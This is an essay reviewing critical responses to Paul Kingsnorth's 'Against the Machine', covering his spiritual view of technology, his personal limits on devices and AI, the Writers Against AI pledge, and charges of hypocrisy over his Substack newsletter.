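Some Christian reviewers accept the supernatural claim. Tyson thinks people who build AI without believing in spirits are conjuring up something they can't recognise. In *Against the Machine?*, Crisis Magazine's reviewer says Kingsnorth's book confirmed his suspicion that AI is demonic. Justin Ariel Bailey is more cautious in Christianity Today. He believes innovation is good in itself, but Kingsnorth has persuaded him that Christians need to think harder about "principalities and powers", the New Testament's phrase for spiritual forces that rule over people.

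Kingsnorth's church seems to have given him words for a suspicion he already had about the internet. Stephen McAlpine observes in The Gospel Coalition's *Against the Machine* that Kingsnorth was a mystic long before he was a Christian and has only switched allegiances. Kingsnorth more or less agrees. He told Plough that moving from Wicca to Christianity wasn't much of a jump, because he already believed in unseen beings and only had to change his mind about which ones were benevolent. Some years before the 2023 essay, he also wrote a short story, "The Basilisk", about the internet as a portal for things to come through. He thought of it as speculative fiction at the time but is no longer sure.

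The Gospel Coalition's other reviewer makes the more theological complaint that Kingsnorth treats human creativity itself as the problem. The reviewer points out that in Genesis God gives people work before they disobey him, so making things can't be the original sin. The complaint is a little unfair, since Kingsnorth told Plough that God made humans to be gardeners, but it exposes a weakness in his argument. If gardening was part of God's plan and the internet wasn't, Kingsnorth needs to say where between the two people went wrong, and he has the same trouble here as he had with the spade and the keyboard.

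The best secular reply is Aaron Labaree's, in Cleveland Review of Books' *What Moloch Wants*. Labaree likes the devil in *Against the Machine* and thinks he would have made a good subject for a novel. Seeing everyone in a New York subway carriage staring at a phone, he feels ashamed and half wishes he could believe they were performing a dark rite. But he sees only convenience, greed and short-sightedness, and is horrified that nobody is really behind it. He goes too far when he says there is no plan, because companies carefully plan how to keep people scrolling. Still, thousands of firms competing for people's attention don't act as a single mind. *The Romance of the Machine*, by a Christian who checked Kingsnorth's history and found a good deal of myth-making in it, reaches a similar conclusion, describing powers that people create by their actions though nobody designed them. That would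 explain why the internet can feel as if it has a will of its own.

Ryan Fairchild, a Latter-day Saint, asks in Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge* why Kingsnorth doesn't act on his own claim. Fairchild argues that if the Machine really is the Antichrist, a few personal limits are far too little, and people should be driving stakes through their phones and burning their computers. He doesn't want them to do that, so he concludes that the claim is untenable. Kingsnorth had recognized the difficulty himself in 2023. If the danger is truly spiritual, he wrote, "this kind of moderation is not going to cut it", and he described the alternative as taking a hammer to the smartphone, selling the laptop and never swiping a screen again.

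## His own limits on technology, and his answer about Substack

Kingsnorth still has a computer. In the last part of the 2023 essay he explains how a person might keep one, using a method he calls technological askesis. *Askesis* is the Greek word Christians use for self-discipline such as monks' fasting, and Kingsnorth wants to apply it to machines. The milder form is for people who have to live with the web. They set limits, such as a number of hours at a screen or a type of device they won't own, and keep to them. The stricter form is for people who think the web has pulled them in too deep. They go offline for good, and he advises them to find others who have done the same and build a community. He compares the first group to lay preachers and the second to desert hermits.

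### The lines he has drawn

He was already avoiding smartphones and satnavs in 2012, long before he developed the theory. By February 2022 he had a dumb phone, and he told Tessa Carman that his children had no smartphones either. The 2023 essay has the longest list of his limits. He won't own a smartphone, scan QR codes, carry a digital "health passport" or use a state-run digital currency. He also does without smart meters and voice assistants such as Alexa, limits his time online and turns the computer off at weekends. In September 2025 he told Sayers that he would never use an AI, and he told Johnson the same, adding "at least consciously". He has told Cherwell that he doesn't use social media.

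The weekend rule is probably the best of these, because he would know at once if he broke it and it doesn't depend on any view about demons. The AI rule is much harder to keep, because search engines and email programs now use AI without the user choosing it. That is presumably why he added "consciously".

Several of his other limits concern surveillance. In an essay for UnHerd, Kingsnorth says the official response to the pandemic changed everything for him, because he hadn't understood the power of the state until he felt it in his own life. He told Hamish McKenzie on Substack's podcast, *The Active Voice*, that the system governments built around the Covid vaccine disturbed him more than the vaccine itself. He regards the smartphone as a monitoring device that people carry voluntarily. In Mere Orthodoxy, he argued that there would have been no vaccine passports without it, and that a state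 that already has everyone's information and QR codes can easily take total control.

He is nearly right about the passports. Europeans could carry their Covid certificates on paper, but somebody at the door usually needed a phone to check the code. His own dumb phone protects him less than he implies, because every mobile phone has to connect to nearby masts, which lets the network operator work out roughly where it is. Giving up apps keeps a great deal of information from advertisers but does much less to stop a government from finding him. He hasn't had to give anything up yet to keep to his line on digital currency, because the European Central Bank has been preparing a digital euro but hasn't issued one.

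### Mark Boyle and the Amish

Kingsnorth's friend Mark Boyle has gone much further. He lived for two years without money, then built a hut in the woods near Kingsnorth and gave up modern technology as completely as he could. In Plough's *not so simple*, he describes waking on the first morning without running water, a clock or a light bulb. He felt free because he would have no more bills, and apprehensive because he was cutting himself off from modern life. He planned to live off the land around him without a chainsaw or a tractor.

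Kingsnorth says Boyle won't touch technology because he knows he would go straight back down the rabbit hole, and he calls this "very Amish". But the Amish mostly practise the milder form of askesis. Many of their communities forbid a telephone in the house but let families share one in a shed, so that a member can ring the vet without bringing the outside world into the home. Kingsnorth thinks that if anybody has got technology right, it is the Amish, yet he writes that drawing lines "has to be a personal project for everyone". The Amish set their limits as a church, whereas someone who sets limits alone can relax them without anyone noticing.

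One reader who commented under Kingsnorth's original essay was trying something closer to the Amish way. The reader's community had spent about half a year with no internet or phone on its land, but people kept driving to the town library to send emails, so they spent more time in a machine and less at home. They then put a wired connection in a small office and were working towards a single shared desktop computer. This seems better than either a smartphone or a ban, because anyone who wants the internet has to decide to walk over there.

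### Raw and cooked barbarians

Kingsnorth later found another pair of names for his two forms of askesis, "raw" and "cooked", in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) by James C. Scott. Scott argues that the hill peoples of Southeast Asia were largely runaways from the taxes and forced labour of the valley states, not primitives whom civilisation had left behind. Chinese officials distinguished between raw and cooked barbarians. A twelfth-century document describes the raw Li, who lived in mountain caves and supplied no labour, and the cooked Li, who had submitted to the state. The officials distrusted the cooked Li too, suspecting them of secretly helping the raw ones.

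In the UnHerd essay, Kingsnorth says that his heart soars when he hears of a monastery with no electricity, but that most people who want to escape are cooked barbarians, who live inside the state without belonging to it. He accepts that some of them now meet online, and that technology can help people resist technocracy, though it can also trap them. According to Brad East's review in Commonweal (January 2026), *Against the Machine* recasts the barbarians as ascetics. The raw ascetic has no internet and no inbox. The cooked ascetic looks assimilated while secretly resisting, and East puts Kingsnorth, with his Substack and podcasts, in this group.

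Sayers quoted a line from the book that attributes the wish to bomb data centres to the raw ascetic's mentality. Kingsnorth answered that destroying a machine could be justified if it threatened life and nobody got hurt, but that the internet has no central computer to hit. He then asked himself whether people should bomb data centres, learn to see differently by reading the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, or do both, and answered, "Probably both, but I don't know."

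The comparison with barbarians doesn't fit easily with Kingsnorth's love of roots. Crisis Magazine points out that the hill peoples escaped by moving around and keeping their identities loose, which isn't much help to a family that wants to stay in one place. A bigger problem is that Scott's runaways withheld the labour and taxes that the state most wanted from them. Internet companies want people's attention and data. Kingsnorth withholds some of both when he leaves his computer off on a Saturday, but when he publishes an essay online, he gives the companies something for other people to look at.

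### Writers Against AI

Kingsnorth's latest limit is on AI, and he invites others to adopt it. In February 2026 he launched a campaign called Writers Against AI, which asks writers to pledge not to use AI in their work, not to support writers who do, and to support writers, illustrators, editors and others whose work is entirely human-made. There is no organisation to join, and Kingsnorth says he has no funding and no plan. Justin Clark, a craftsman in Colorado, made logos that anyone who takes the pledges can use for free.

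Kingsnorth had a personal reason to start it. The AI company Anthropic had pirated four of his books, including *Alexandria*, his novel about an AI that tries to persuade the last humans to leave their bodies. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books.

The first pledge is clear enough, and a writer can keep it. The second will be difficult to keep if, as Kingsnorth expects, AI writing becomes indistinguishable from human writing, because readers will then have to rely on the author's word. A campaign like this might still change what publishers ask for. One author commented that they were the first at Search Press to request a statement that a book contained no AI, and that the publisher now asks all its authors whether they want one.

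### The charge of hypocrisy

The simplest complaint about Kingsnorth's criticism of technology is that he publishes it on the internet. Crisis Magazine's reviewer says Kingsnorth doesn't have to use a computer for a living, since he owns fertile land and could farm it, get off the grid and be at peace with himself.

This isn't very realistic. Kingsnorth has two and a half acres, with vegetable gardens, chickens and a small orchard. The average Irish farm is about thirty times that size, and many Irish farmers still need another income. He could also point to Boyle, whose articles about life without technology drew angry comments from Guardian readers, including "I bet you use the dentist!" The charge of hypocrisy isn't very useful if even a man with no electricity can't escape it.

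In one of his three replies, Kingsnorth told Cherwell that nobody can escape the Machine now, because everyone needs a connection for things like banking and travel. That explains why he has the internet at home, but not why he runs a newsletter.

His second reply is that he has to write online because otherwise he wouldn't have a career. He had put it more mildly to McKenzie, saying that he somehow managed to live by writing and that Substack had helped. Some writers manage without a computer. Wendell Berry, whose essays Kingsnorth edited in 2017, announced in 1987 that he wasn't going to buy one, and went on writing by hand while his wife typed. Boyle wrote his Guardian articles by hand and posted them to an editor, who typed them up for the website. But Berry had made his name when magazines paid better, and Boyle has very few bills. Kingsnorth's reply was stronger in 2021 than it is now.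 He was supporting a family when he started the newsletter that year, and he couldn't have known that it would lead to a New York Times bestseller.

The third reply is the best. In the 2023 essay he says he was testing how much independence is still possible, not trying to live a "pure" life. He says openly that his arrangement is imperfect, whereas a hypocrite secretly breaks a standard he claims to meet. Kingsnorth also follows most of his own advice, which is to get rid of smartphones and social media accounts. One exception is his YouTube channel, since Australia's law for under-16s counts YouTube as social media. In the guide to his newsletter, he says his website is the only other place to find him on the internet, but he mentions the channel a few lines later.

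Andrew Perlot, reviewing the book on his own Substack, admits that Kingsnorth may be no more of a hypocrite than he is, since he writes online about the joys of going offline. But Perlot adds that he himself doesn't think the internet is turning into the Antichrist. The distinction is fair, and his criticism is a gentler version of Ryan Fairchild's complaint in Wayfare.

### The burglar's meat

A more serious objection comes from Kingsnorth's own theory. He opened the Writers Against AI essay with a passage from McLuhan, who says it is the stance of a "technological idiot" to think that only the use of a medium matters. McLuhan compares the content of a medium to meat that a burglar brings to distract the watchdog. If he is right, an essay against screens distracts readers from the effects of the medium just as any other content does. A subscriber who reads it on a phone is still using the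 phone, and may well look at something else on it afterwards.

Kingsnorth is aware that he criticizes the internet while publishing on it. Mind Matters (2024) describes a YouTube video in which he asked whether the internet really needs more "content". He says he has published hundreds of articles, talks, essays and podcasts on Substack in five years.

His best defence would be that media differ. A reader can finish an emailed essay or print it, while a feed shows something new at every swipe and never ends. McKenzie's programme notes list "Substack as old-fashioned, in a good way" as one of the topics he discussed with Kingsnorth. This fits the modest version of Kingsnorth's argument, that some designs encourage bad habits, and makes the newsletter one of the milder cases. McLuhan, however, thought print had reshaped the mind too, and blamed it for the habit of breaking things into uniform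 parts that led to the assembly line. Kingsnorth says the book may be the only technology he ever fell in love with. If he takes his epigraph literally, he can't treat either the book or the newsletter as harmless.

Substack seems to have affected his writing. East, who says he was prepared to adore *Against the Machine*, found it tedious and proposed that it belongs to a new genre, the "Substack Book". He thinks any of its twenty-seven chapters would have been fine as a newsletter, but together they become preachy, and short commands such as "Buckle up" lose their force. Victorian novelists also wrote in instalments, and some of their books didn't suffer much for it. But a newsletter writer has to win readers' attention again with each issue, which would explain why the book repeats the same alarm in chapter after chapter.

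The effect on readers is harder to judge. One commented that a Kingsnorth essay had started their journey to the Orthodox Church. When the reader asked why he had chosen it, Kingsnorth answered "Come and see!" So his writing led at least one person from the screen to a church with other people in it, though other readers presumably just went on to another essay.

Kingsnorth worries that moderation won't be enough, because people online are supplying the material for their own replacement. This applies to his own work. His essays have been free for everyone since the start of 2026, which makes them easier for AI companies to collect. Going back to paper wouldn't solve this, because Anthropic took his printed novel *Alexandria*.

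### Selling dissent

Dee has a different worry, that the whole anti-technology movement may have become a product. She borrows from Mark Fisher, the British critic who wrote *Capitalist Realism*, the idea that the market can absorb any opposition to it. A manifesto against the Machine becomes a bestseller, and homestead life becomes an Instagram category with brand partnerships. She says that speakers who charge $30,000 on the anti-technology circuit have become the market they used to warn people about.

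Dee acknowledges that Kingsnorth needs to pay his mortgage and says she is glad he wrote the book. Her impatience is mostly with the people around him and those who came after him, and she doesn't say that he charges such fees. His newsletter also fits her description less well than it used to. For its first years, like most of Substack, it offered some posts to everyone and the rest to paying subscribers. Kingsnorth wrote in *Welcome to the Abbey* that their money would support his family and keep him independent. Since 2026 everything has been free, and readers give money if they want to.

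East put Kingsnorth's Substack at more than 77,000 subscribers in January 2026, and Kingsnorth counted nearly 85,000 readers early that year. Neither figure gives the number of paying subscribers. A free newsletter of that size is also excellent publicity for the books he sells.

Kingsnorth once described the problem better than Dee does. In a passage that the critic Alan Jacobs quotes on his blog, ayjay, Kingsnorth writes about "Paul Kingsnorth" as a character with a public reputation and certain opinions. He says his income is "in some way reliant on keeping this fiction going". He means that he has become stuck inside a story about himself that he is paid to tell, not that he is lying. A writer in that position might lose income if he decided that smartphones were not so bad.

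Yet he has disappointed his audiences before. He was an environmental activist and gave it up, and in 2023 he finished his series of thirty essays on the Machine and began writing about holy wells and saints. He says subscribers have come and gone. The change of subject may not have hurt him much, since his account of becoming a Christian is one of his most widely read essays, but if he were only selling a product, he would probably have kept writing about the Machine.

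The new campaign may be easier to turn into a product than the newsletter. In a comment under the manifesto, another reader recommended a small American publisher of military science fiction that prints "AI Free: Made with Soul" on the back of its books. Kingsnorth made his logos free so that nobody could own them, but that won't stop publishers from using such labels to help sell books.

### Why Substack?

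Even if Kingsnorth has to be online, he doesn't have to be on Substack. Writers there can take their subscribers' email addresses to another company. The technology newsletter Platformer did this in January 2024, moving to Ghost, a non-profit rival, because it objected to Substack's handling of pro-Nazi newsletters.

Kingsnorth would have reasons of his own to leave Substack. The company takes a tenth of what subscribers pay, and one of its main investors is Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen. When The Free Press published Kingsnorth's essay against the internet in 2023, it presented the essay as a reply to Andreessen's piece from the day before, which argued that AI would save the world. Substack also shows writers how many people open their emails, a small part of the monitoring he complains about. Under his second pledge, a writer would lose his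 support for doing what Substack did with its own interview with him, which it illustrated with a picture from the image generator DALL-E of an iPhone watching a bearded man's baptism from the sky.

If he left Substack, he would mainly lose a way to reach new readers. The site brings them to him through recommendations and, since 2023, through Notes, a feed of short posts much like the social media he tells other people to quit.

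Another reader of the 2023 essay, who was thinking of starting a newsletter with some Dutch friends and passing copies around by hand, asked Kingsnorth why he didn't publish on paper. Printing and posting 85,000 copies of every essay from the west of Ireland would be absurd, but he could print a few hundred for people who have given up the internet, as he has sometimes advised. The raw ascetics he admires don't have email, so at present they have to wait for his books.
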